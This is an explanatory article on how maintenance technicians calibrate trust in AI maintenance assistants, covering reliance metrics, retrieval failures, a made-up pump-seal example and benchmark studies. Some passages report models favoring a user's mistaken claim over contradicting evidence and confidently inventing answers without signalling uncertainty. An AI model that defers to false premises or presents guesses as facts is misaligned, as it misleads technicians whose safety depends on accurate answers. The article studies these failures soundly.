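# How field technicians calibrate their trust in AI maintenance answers

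## Maintenance assistants and what calibrated trust means

A maintenance assistant is software that answers a technician's question with a diagnosis or instructions. Its answers come from a language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next. Maintenance products usually add retrieval, which searches manuals and repair records for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. A technician can ask "hydraulic pressure drops when the boom is up, what do I check first?" and get an answer to act on within seconds.

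Field technicians know their trade but usually know nothing about machine learning. They may be alone in a hangar at night, or beside an excavator with a customer waiting, and have no colleague nearby to check the AI's answer. A wrong step can crush a hand or wreck a gearbox. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) considers a chat interface for nuclear plant staff and describes two ways a language model's errors can do harm. If users miss an error, they may draw a wrong conclusion about the plant. If they spot it, they may trust the tool less next time, even if its answer is then correct.

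Several companies had maintenance assistants in service by the end of 2026. For aircraft, webAI sells Frontline, which stores the complete manual set for one aircraft type, about 34,000 pages, on an iPad and searches it offline (webAI, 2026). Every answer includes the manual page it came from. Customers whose rules forbid machine-written text can choose a mode that shows only the pages.

Frontline's performance figures are webAI's own. The company reports 88.9% of answers correct on 166 questions about a much smaller set, 5,244 pages of Air Force technical orders. It describes the test as independently validated but does not name the validator. It also reports that documentation searches during one engine change fell from as much as 16 hours to as little as 20 minutes. According to Maintworld's *AI Cuts Aircraft Engine-Change Manual Searches From 16 Hours to 20 Minutes*, the European operator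 is unnamed, nobody has independently verified the result, and the time saved is in searching, not in changing the engine. The 16-hour figure is also hard to reproduce. In webAI's *The future of frontline work in aviation*, engineers make 37 trips to the documentation at around fifteen minutes each, which comes to a little over nine hours.

Fluke's maintenance software, eMaint AI, takes spoken questions on plant floors, according to IndustryWeek's *Fluke Puts Large Language Models to the Test* (2026). It also drafts work procedures from manuals. Fluke's general manager, Jay Hack, puts these drafts at 80% to 90% correct, and people still have to validate them. Bobcat, which makes compact construction machines, launched a fault-finding assistant across its North American dealer network, according to The Construction Index's *Bobcat rolls out AI troubleshooting tool* (2026). The headline of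 Raczon (2026), *From CES to 600 Techs a Day*, gives the scale of use as 600 technicians a day.

PYMNTS's *Ford and Rockwell Fast-Track Rookie Technicians With AI* (2026) describes Ford dealership mechanics who can follow AI instructions to pull the engine from a Super Duty pickup, a job they have never done. Technicians rely mainly on their knowledge of the trade to catch bad instructions, so they are less protected when doing a job for the first time.

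### Trust and reliance

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help an individual reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. For a maintenance assistant, trust is the user's expectation that the answer will be right. Reliance is acting on the answer, such as by closing the valve or ordering the part.

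In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a tool (it was right about this pump last month) shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes the intention to use the tool, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. A technician who trusts the assistant may not bother to ask it because both hands are inside a gearbox. Another who distrusts it may follow it anyway because the line is down and the manual is in another building. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* with the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides to follow the advice.

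Measured trust is only loosely linked to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with following the AI's recommendations at r = 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI's help, and showed half of them which words had driven the AI's verdict. The two groups rated their trust almost identically, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. But when people first got a review wrong and the AI got it right, those who saw the highlighted words switched to the right answer 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% for those who didn't. That difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.05), so it is weak evidence on its own. Still, an employer who surveys technicians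 about their trust in the assistant will learn rather little about what they do when it is wrong.

### When trust fits the tool

The standard terms for relying on automation too much or too little are older than language models. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's choice to turn the automation on or off.

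Misuse is relying on the assistant too much. A technician misuses it by tightening a bolt to the torque value it gives, without opening the cited page, when that value is for a different engine variant. Lee and See give larger examples, such as the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene in a faulty navigation system until the ship ran aground.

Disuse is neglecting automation that could help, and Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. Designers often forget to account for how rare a fault is. If one bearing in a thousand is failing and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones, the crew will chase about ten false alarms for every real one and will soon ignore them all. Technicians are likely to ignore an assistant too if it keeps attributing faults to a sensor that turns out to be fine. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without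 regard for how this affects the people who still work with it. A manager who takes the printed manuals off the floor because "the tablet has it" might be an example.

Misuse and disuse describe behavior. Lee and See used three properties to describe how well the trust behind that behavior matches what the machine can do.

A technician's trust is calibrated when it matches how often the assistant is right. If an assistant answers nine in ten hydraulic questions correctly, a technician who expects nine in ten is well calibrated. One who expects ten in ten overtrusts it, and one who expects five in ten distrusts it.

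Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Suppose an assistant is right 98% of the time on a current loader with complete manuals, but 60% of the time on a thirty-year-old model with only half its manual scanned. A technician who expects 85% on the new machine and 80% on the old one notices the difference but badly underestimates it. His trust may look about right when averaged over a mixed fleet, so poor resolution is easy to miss.

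Specificity describes what a technician's trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, a technician trusts each function of the tool separately. Fluke's software is a good case for this, because it both takes spoken questions and translates manuals, and it once turned "machine was jamming" into the Italian for "machine marmalade". A good record with spoken questions is no evidence that it translates well. Sales copy tends to encourage trust in the tool as a whole. Construction Equipment's *Caterpillar Unveils Cat AI Assistant* presents that tool to technicians as "a dependable partner", applying the same description to finding the right manual section and to giving step-by-step repair guidance.

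Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the assistant's capability changes. If a manufacturer revises a procedure and the tablet still holds last quarter's manual, technicians should trust answers about that procedure less until the manual is updated.

Calibrated trust matches how often the assistant is right on the kind of question being asked. An overall accuracy figure, such as webAI's 88.9%, is only a starting point for calibrating it.

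### Four cases and two rates

An answer is right or wrong, and the technician follows it or rejects it. That gives four cases.

| | Technician follows it | Technician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Each kind of mistake has its own rate:

- Overreliance rate = wrong answers followed ÷ wrong answers given
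- Under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ right answers given

The denominators matter. The overreliance rate ignores everything the technician did with right answers, so a long run of good advice cannot dilute it.

Schemmer and colleagues also judge reliance case by case, but they define the two mistakes more narrowly. In their experiments, people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. Overreliance means giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. Their two scores measure how often people avoid these mistakes. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of wrong advice that people rejected when their first answer was right, and *relative AI reliance* is the share of right advice that they accepted when their first answer was wrong. Both scores exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed at the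 outset.

Schemmer and colleagues have a real objection to the plainer rates. Two mechanics might each replace a healthy pump after the assistant blames it. The first had already settled on the pump, while the second had correctly suspected a clogged filter until the assistant talked him out of it. The plain overreliance rate counts both, but Schemmer and colleagues would count only the second, because only he changed his mind on the assistant's advice.

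Their scores require a record of the technician's diagnosis before he sees the AI's answer, and in the field there usually isn't one. He asks because he does not yet have a diagnosis, or has a hunch that nobody wrote down. The plain rates require only the AI's answer, what the technician did, and what turned out to be wrong with the machine. They measure how often bad advice ended in a bad action but don't show whether the advice caused it.

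Researchers have not settled on one method either. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that ten used the plain approach, ten used Schemmer's and two used a third. The participants in 20 of the 22 were lay people or crowd workers, so hardly any of these results come from people doing their own jobs.

### One hundred answers

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, which is close to the accuracy webAI reports. Technician A follows all 100. Technician B follows 80 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones.

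A followed all 10 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 100%, and rejected none of the 90 right ones, an underreliance rate of 0%. B followed 3 of the 10 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 30%, and rejected 10 of the 90 right ones, an underreliance rate of about 11%.

Technician C rejects 17 correct answers because they call for taking off a cover that is a nuisance to refit.

| | A | B | C |
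|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 90) | 90 | 80 | 73 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 10) | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Share of all answers followed | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| Overreliance rate | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 11% | 19% |

B and C followed the same share of answers, but B caught seven of the ten bad ones and C caught none. A usage log that records only how often people accept the assistant's advice does not show this difference.

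A technician can follow the same share of answers as the assistant gets right and still follow wrong ones. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a technician who follows 90 answers out of 100 could be following all the right ones, or 80 right ones and all 10 wrong ones. Eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported this kind of agreement figure, and the two reviewers state clearly that it does not show whether the reliance was appropriate.

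Adding up well-handled cases can also give a higher score to someone who catches no wrong answers. A caught none but handled 90 of the 100 answers well by following every right one, while B handled 87 well by following 80 right answers and rejecting 7 wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people were no better at catching wrong advice, which they overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance.

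Whether A or B is the better technician depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. B avoided seven wrong actions that A took, but rejected ten good answers. B is therefore better if following a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (10 ÷ 7). That threshold is low for maintenance, where rejecting a right answer may mean fifteen minutes with the manual, while following a wrong one can mean a new gearbox, or worse. However, B's 30% is uncertain because it is based on only ten wrong answers, and the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

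None of these numbers measures trust directly. Technician A might believe that the assistant never errs, or might correctly believe that it errs one time in ten and follow every answer because the bad ones look just like the good ones. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if errors are random and nobody can detect them, the best policy for performance is to always follow the AI if it does better on average than the person, and never follow it if it does worse. Following only some answers improves performance only where wrong answers have some pattern a person can learn. A technician can also verify an answer by comparing it with the manual, a gauge or the machine itself before acting on it.

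## How an assistant produces an answer and where it goes wrong

Whether a technician can catch a wrong answer depends partly on how the error arose. An assistant takes in a question, retrieves material, writes an answer and displays it. Errors occur at each step, and only some leave a trace on the screen.

### From the question to the screen

Questions often leave out details that affect the answer. "How do I reset the burner on the small boiler?" doesn't give the boiler's model or the version of its controls. A colleague standing at the boiler would read the plate, but an assistant has only the text and whatever the software attaches to it, such as an equipment number from the work order. When De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) removed the description of the equipment from questions in *DiagnosticIQ*, a multiple-choice test of maintenance decisions, the accuracy of three language models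 fell by 8.6% to 10.2%.

A question can also contain a mistake. If a technician asks how to replace a stuck relief valve when the valve is fine, the assistant may just list the replacement steps. Retrieving the right evidence doesn't always prevent this. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which models could favor a user's claim over database evidence that contradicted it.

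For retrieval, the software usually cuts manuals and repair records into short passages and searches for those that best match the question. Keyword search looks for the same words. Semantic search compares meanings, so "pump is weeping" can find a passage about seal leakage. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, compared the two on 534 questions about which sensor readings go with which equipment failures. Their programs chose answers by finding similar questions with known answers, without using a language model. Two kinds of keyword search got 56% and 59% right, semantic search 71%, and a mixture 73%. The programs didn't search manuals, so these figures don't measure how often an assistant misses a page, but they show how much the search method can matter.

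Semantic search can easily rank the wrong maintenance page first unless the software filters by equipment variant and procedure revision before it searches. The seal procedures for two variants of a pump mean nearly the same thing and may differ only in one step and a letter of the model code. Last year's revision of a procedure may be just as similar to this year's.

Some assistants let the language model write the search terms, so a gap in the model's knowledge can spoil the search too. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives an example from software: a model asked about "MCP" should search for "Model Context Protocol", and won't find useful results if it searches for "Multi Client Persistence". The same problem can arise with plant abbreviations, which are at least as ambiguous.

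The model then writes the answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from the question, the retrieved passages and what it has written so far. It can drop a caution while shortening a page into six steps. If it is given passages from two procedures, it can start with one and finish with the other. It can also invent a value. If the passage says to tighten the bolts "to the torque in Table 7" and the search didn't return Table 7, the model may fill in a plausible number.

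The display determines how much of this the technician can see. A phone screen may hide the cautions behind a "show more" button or leave out the revision date. A link to the source page, like the one in webAI's Frontline, keeps some of the evidence available, but the technician has to open it.

| Error | What the technician sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken premise accepted | An answer that agrees with his own diagnosis | Testing the part before replacing it |
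| Wrong variant | A genuine procedure, perhaps with a genuine page link | Comparing the machine's plate with the models listed in the manual |
| Outdated revision | A genuine procedure, with an old date if the screen shows dates | The list of current revisions |
| Missed page | General advice, or an answer that looks complete | Looking in the manual's index |
| Omitted caution | A tidy list of steps | Reading the whole page, including warnings before step 1 |
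| Two procedures blended | Steps in a believable order, perhaps with two page links | Following one procedure through the manual |
| Invented value | A number of a believable size in the right units | The table that should contain the number |

### An invented example: the pump seal

This example is made up, including the pump. A technician in a food plant has a leaking transfer pump and asks the assistant, "How do I replace the mechanical seal on a P-200?" The plate on his pump reads P-200B, but he leaves off the B because everyone in the plant does.

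The P-200A has a vent that opens automatically when the pump stops, so its seal procedure has no step for releasing pressure. The P-200B has no such vent, so liquid stays trapped under pressure in the casing after the motor stops and the valves on both sides are closed. The P-200B manual therefore tells the technician to open a bleed valve and wait for the casing gauge to read zero before loosening anything.

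The search ranks the P-200A page first because its heading, "Mechanical seal replacement", closely matches the question. The P-200B page comes second because its manual calls the same part a "shaft seal cartridge". The assistant passes only the top page to the model, which turns it into seven clear steps, starting with locking out the motor, closing both valves and removing the coupling guard. Step five is to loosen the seal plate, which on the P-200B sprays hot liquid at the technician.

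The answer accurately reports everything on the page the model received. If the technician opens the link, he will find that the two agree line by line. The only sign of the error on the page is "P-200A" in small type at the foot. To catch the error, he would have to compare that code with the plate on his pump, look at the casing gauge, or know from experience that pumps hold pressure. The cited page is therefore much more useful for checking what the model wrote than for checking whether the search found the right page.

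### When the model does not know

An assistant that retrieves no useful page can admit it or answer anyway. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models do the latter on factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the current version, which models answer in their own words. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is:

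Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Fully correct answers don't enter into it. The rate describes what a model does with the questions it fails to get right.

Leading models can score very differently on the same test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, both at maximum effort, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, both at high effort.

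The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The model with a rate of 59% gets about 24 of the other 40 wrong, while the one with a rate of 4% gets about two wrong and mostly declines the rest. A technician using the second model will hear "I don't know" far more often, which is annoying but sends him to the manual. The first model gives him about 24 wrong answers mixed in with 60 right ones.

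The rate can also change greatly from one model to the next. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. If a vendor replaces the model behind an assistant, what technicians have learned about when it guesses may no longer apply.

The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and engineering, and the humanities. They test recall, whereas a maintenance assistant usually has passages to work from, so these percentages are not error rates for maintenance answers. The percentages are most relevant when the search finds nothing or returns the wrong page. A low guessing rate still would not have helped with the pump seal, because the model had a page to work from and no reason to decline.

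### Recognizing a rule without applying it

DiagnosticIQ comes closer to a technician's work. De Silva and colleagues started with 118 rules that engineers had written for monitoring building equipment such as boilers, chillers and air handlers. Each rule links sensor conditions to things worth inspecting or repairing. They generated 6,690 questions from these rules. A typical question describes a machine, gives the conditions that triggered an alarm, and offers four possible actions.

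The best of 29 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73.6%, averaged so that each of 16 equipment types counted equally. With ten options instead of four, it scored 59.8%. Its scores varied widely by equipment type. It scored above 85% on boilers but below 35% on pumps when it had ten options. Scores for equipment types with only a few rules behind them are rough, but a plant manager would still be unwise to assume that 73.6% applies to every machine on the site.

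The most worrying result came when the researchers reversed the comparisons in the conditions, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added "None of the above" as an option. "None of the above" was then the correct answer, because the original action no longer followed from the conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original action 63% of the time. None of the eight models tested this way chose "None of the above" on more than 24% of the questions.

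A technician could run into this when a machine shows the opposite of its usual fault. If the assistant draws on many cases of high discharge pressure, a technician who reports low pressure may get the advice for high pressure. That advice will look sensible because it fits the machine's usual fault.

Wording also affects accuracy. Rewriting the formal conditions as ordinary prose lowered scores by an average of 4.2 percentage points across 17 models. In a separate test with ten options, no model answered more than 51.5% of questions correctly in both their original and altered wording. Technicians don't type formal conditions, so scores on the standard questions may overstate how well an assistant can answer from their descriptions.

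Nine practitioners also answered questions from the test and averaged 45.0%, well below the best models. This suggests that many technicians could not spot a wrong answer from memory. But the practitioners worked without an assistant, so their scores don't show whether they would follow bad advice from one. The models date from early 2026, and their newer successors may do better.

### A language model on top of a diagnostic tool

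Many plants already have software that diagnoses faults from sensor readings. A conversational assistant added to this software uses a language model to combine the diagnosis with other evidence and explain the result. This carries a risk, because the model can also override the software's diagnosis.

Kim tested this by asking seven language models to tell normal operation from five kinds of fault in 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. Each model first made a diagnosis from a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables. It then repeated the task with no new information, so Kim could see how much its answers changed anyway. Finally, it received the same summary plus the diagnosis of a specialist, a small statistical model Kim had trained on data from the plant.

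The language models were right 64.67% of the time alone and 77.43% of the time with the specialist's diagnosis. But the specialist alone was right 83.33% of the time, so a plant that already had it would have lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by adding the language model (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0). Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 92.76% of the time.

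Kim's counts make it possible to see where the accuracy went. Seven models and 150 runs give 1,050 cases.

| Who was right alone | Cases | Specialist right | Model right after seeing the specialist's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 580 | 571 |
| Specialist only | 295 | 295 | 155 |
| Language model only | 99 | 0 | 84 |
| Neither | 76 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 1,050 | 875 | 813 |

The models missed 140 of 295 chances to be corrected, and they replaced a right answer with a wrong one in only 15 of 99 cases. The second figure is only partly reassuring, because the models rarely followed bad advice but often didn't follow good advice either.

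The table also shows why a language model can lower accuracy even when it catches many of the specialist tool's mistakes. The tool was wrong in 175 cases, and the models reached the right answer in 87 of them, about half. They replaced only 17% of the tool's correct diagnoses with wrong ones, but because the tool had been right in 875 cases, that added 149 errors. When a tool is this accurate, a model that fixes half of the tool's mistakes must spoil fewer than about 10% of the tool's correct diagnoses to improve accuracy, and the limit is lower for more accurate tools.

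Telling the models to weigh both sources and not defer automatically to either didn't help overall, because harmful acceptances fell from 15 to 6 but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161. When Kim also showed the models their own earlier diagnoses, they missed 215 of the 295 corrections and accuracy fell to 72.2%. Chat software normally keeps earlier answers in the conversation, so a model may stick to its first diagnosis even after a technician runs the diagnostic tool and reports the result. Kim could not tell whether the additional missed corrections were caused by the earlier diagnosis itself or only by its position just before the final instruction.

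The models also failed in different ways. Kim scored them with Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, treating the language model as the advice-taker. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 96.6% of the corrections it needed but kept only 25% of its right answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its right answers but accepted none of the corrections it needed. Opus 5.5 alone was as accurate as the specialist, so ignoring the specialist didn't reduce overall accuracy, but the plant gained nothing from using both.

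The 5.9-point penalty may not apply generally. Kim chose a specialist that made enough mistakes to study, and the prompt described its diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence", which may have encouraged the models to discount it. On two other datasets, both from real bearings, 18 of 22 comparisons showed no clear difference between the combination and the better source alone. Three favored the better source and one favored the combination. So adding a language model doesn't always do harm, but a plant can't assume that it helps. A buyer needs the vendor to compare the assistant with the existing tool alone, not only with an unaided language model.

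A technician who sees only the final diagnosis can't tell that the tool's diagnosis was different. If the screen shows the tool's diagnosis next to the model's, he at least knows there is something to check.

### Limiting what the model can use

Condition Insight, a system from IBM, restricts the evidence available to its model before the model writes anything. It summarizes the condition of a piece of equipment and recommends actions, which people then review, but it doesn't give step-by-step repair instructions. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's use inside maintenance-planning software and an evaluation covering about 1,500 machines and other assets at 14 sites.

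Ordinary software first turns work orders, meter readings, alerts and known ways the equipment can fail into a structured packet of evidence. For example, a year of temperature readings might become a baseline and a note that the last three weeks were unusually high. The language model writes only from this packet. It also labels the equipment "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data", and a set of fixed rules determines the label independently. A mismatch between the two labels signals an error in the model's reasoning. The "Not Enough Data" label is useful in a maintenance system, and a substantial share of the equipment received it.

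The share of the model's statements that lacked support fell from 21.4% with raw records as input to 0.3% with the structured packet and the same instructions. Adding explicit rules to the instructions raised agreement with the rule-based label from 70% to 91%, although unsupported statements rose to 0.8%.

Another language model did the judging, and a second judge found the same pattern. The size of the improvement is less certain because O'Donncha and colleagues count a statement as unsupported if the structured packet contains no evidence for it. A true statement drawn from the raw records could therefore count as unsupported if the packet's summary left out that detail, which would make the raw version look worse than it was.

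These figures, like Kim's results, DiagnosticIQ and the guessing rates, measure software, not what technicians do with an answer. An answer can also be supported by the evidence and still be wrong for the machine. The pump-seal answer would pass a check of this kind if the packet contained the P-200A page, because every step in the answer has a source.

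## How people without machine-learning training gain and lose trust in AI advice

Technicians see an AI's answer but not the search or the model behind it, so they have to base their trust on other things: their expectations of the tool, their employer's approval of it, how confident its answers sound, whether those answers work, and their opinion of their own skill. Yamani and colleagues use a model by Hoff and Bashir in which reputation and prior knowledge set a person's initial trust, and experience with the tool then adjusts it. Because this adjustment is slow, initial trust that is too high or too low can last a long time.

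### Before the first question

In *The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) asked students to find a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from either a machine or another person. The students expected the machine to do better, but they were more likely to ignore good help from the machine than from the person. Dzindolet and colleagues explain this with a "perfect automation schema", the belief that machines hardly ever err. People who hold this belief forgive a colleague's mistake, because everyone makes mistakes, but take a machine's mistake to mean that it doesn't work.

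Many people still have high expectations of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, and about 46% agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Respondents answered this question after a task in which they had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

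Technicians rarely choose their own AI assistant. *Trust in AI in commercial aviation maintenance* describes an industry adopting AI as a quick remedy for a shortage of mechanics. The tool therefore comes approved by people responsible for safety, so a technician may reasonably assume that somebody has tested it.

Telling people that an AI adviser has been thoroughly tested affects some groups more than others. Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and others that testing was still going on. Participants told that testing was extensive changed their answers after AI advice only 1.7 percentage points more often. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey.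 The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing and 4.6% when it hadn't. The comparison group's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favor, and outside the laboratory they would probably be right. But right and wrong advice came equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets gained nothing by heeding the description. A plant could produce the same result by announcing that its assistant is "validated" when the validation covered only the newer machines. That announcement would mislead the technicians who pay most attention to official statements. Neither experiment involved an employer, and a supervisor's word probably influences technicians more than a sentence in a survey would.

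### How the answer reads

An experienced colleague who isn't sure will usually pause, or say "I think it's the relief valve, but check." A language model can produce a tidy numbered list at the same speed whether or not it has found the right page of the manual.

According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), people normally start checking their work when a problem feels difficult. Instant, fluent answers remove that feeling, so people, especially novices, tend to accept them. The review also describes how people who receive a complete solution no longer build their own and may settle for whatever looks plausible. Much of this research comes from education, where mistakes usually matter less than in maintenance work. A mechanic with his hand near a shaft has more reason to be careful than a student does, but also less time.

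Confident wording is useful evidence only if the assistant sounds less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The invented pump-seal answer would have read the same for the P-200A, where it was right, and for the P-200B, where following it got the technician sprayed.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

The best-known experiments on how trust changes with use are in Lee and Moray's *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992). Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant over many trials, choosing between automatic and manual control, while the researchers introduced faults. Participants' trust depended on how the plant was performing, whether there was a fault, and how much they had trusted it before. Trust therefore fell after a fault and recovered over several trials.

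In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), Lee and Moray found that people's use of automatic controls depended on both their trust in the controls and their confidence in working by hand. They generally used the automatic controls when their trust was greater than their self-confidence, and otherwise worked by hand.

Suppose two mechanics both expect an assistant to be right about a gearbox eight times in ten. One has rebuilt forty gearboxes and thinks he would be right nine times in ten. The other has never opened one. The first will probably rely on his own judgment and the second will probably follow the assistant's advice, although both would get the same score on a trust survey.

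Horowitz and Kahn found a small effect in the same direction as Lee and Moray. Their participants practiced on five aircraft with immediate feedback, and each additional correct practice answer lowered the rate of changing an answer after AI advice by about 1.1 points. People who did well in practice also had better grounds for keeping their answers, so the result doesn't separate confidence from skill.

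Self-confidence can be wrong too, and AI help seems to inflate it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than people normally do but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments with some 500 participants and reports that the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. A technician who takes credit for what the assistant contributed may also think he would have spotted a bad answer.

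People can also trust an AI too much. Horowitz and Kahn cite work by Chong and colleagues (2022) in which people often blamed themselves for a poor AI's failures and kept relying on it. An apprentice whose repair fails after he follows a wrong instruction may well conclude that he did the step badly. He then loses confidence in himself when he should trust the assistant less, and he is more likely to follow its next answer.

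### What a run of good answers proves

Even a technician who notices every mistake and blames the right party needs a lot of answers to learn how reliable an assistant is. If the assistant is wrong with probability *e*, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *e* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

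Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 6% for 50 right answers, and the exact figure is 5.8%.

| Right answers in a row, none wrong | Error rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 50 | up to 6% |
| 100 | up to 3% |
| 300 | up to 1% |

The true error rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the technician can't tell from the run of good answers. One person might take several months to ask fifty questions, and an error rate of 6% means about one wrong answer in seventeen.

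Luck also gives different people different impressions of the same tool. If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of 20 right answers in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Among 600 technicians, about 73 would see no errors in their first 20 answers, and some of them would no doubt tell their colleagues that the assistant is never wrong.

The calculation depends on four assumptions that can't be relied on in maintenance: the technician finds out whether each answer was right, every question is equally hard, errors are independent, and the assistant doesn't change.

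The hardest part is often finding out whether an answer was wrong. A pump that starts after a repair seems to confirm the answer, but a bolt tightened to the wrong torque may hold for months and fail during someone else's shift. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers whose effects appear soon enough for the technician to connect them to the answer. A run of *n* good-looking answers then limits *e* × *d* rather than the error rate *e* itself, so the upper bound on *e* becomes about 3/(*n* × *d*). If the effects of a quarter of wrong answers appear in time, 50 good-looking answers are consistent with an error rate of up to about 23%.

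Questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose 45 of the 50 were about routine jobs on current machines and five were about intermittent electrical faults. Those five give an upper bound of 45% on the error rate for electrical faults, so the technician still knows almost nothing about how reliable the assistant is on them. If he trusts it as much on these faults as on routine jobs, he is overtrusting it where he most needs help.

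Errors in AI answers are seldom independent. Fifty questions about one pump may all draw on the same correct page, which makes them closer to one test repeated fifty times. Technicians should also restart their count of correct answers, at least in part, whenever the vendor replaces the model or the manufacturer revises the manual, but they may not hear about either change.

People learn little about an AI aid's rare errors from ordinary use. This is one argument for failure exposure, which is training that shows learners real mistakes the aid has made.

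### Does knowing about AI help?

The evidence that teaching people about AI would make up for slow learning from experience is weaker than it first looks.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to think they understand it and rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to be more discerning. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one "AI background" score. The predicted rate of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20% at the lowest scores to 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest.

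That curve measures how readily people moved toward the advice, whether it was right or wrong. So although it looks like the expected curve, it doesn't show how often people were misled. The upper end is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of some 9,000 answered both of the survey's AI quiz questions correctly. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a conversational assistant.

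The West Point comparison is more useful here because Kahn and colleagues looked separately at wrong advice. After adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and practice scores, they estimated that cadets changed to the wrong answer in 8.3% of the trials with wrong AI advice, against 18.2% for the comparison group. The cadets also knew far more about AI, but that may not explain the difference.

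But neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice in that analysis. Kahn and colleagues' preferred explanation is that West Point's training in high-stakes decisions protected the cadets, though they accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were also Americans earning a small course bonus in 2025, while the comparison group came from nine countries and took part three years earlier. The result is encouraging, but I would not build a technician training program on it.

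Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials with AI advice. These percentages don't measure under-reliance, because they seem to count people who were right from the start and kept their answer as having rejected the advice. The totals behind them match the number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the person already agreed with it, and "following" meant changing one's answer.

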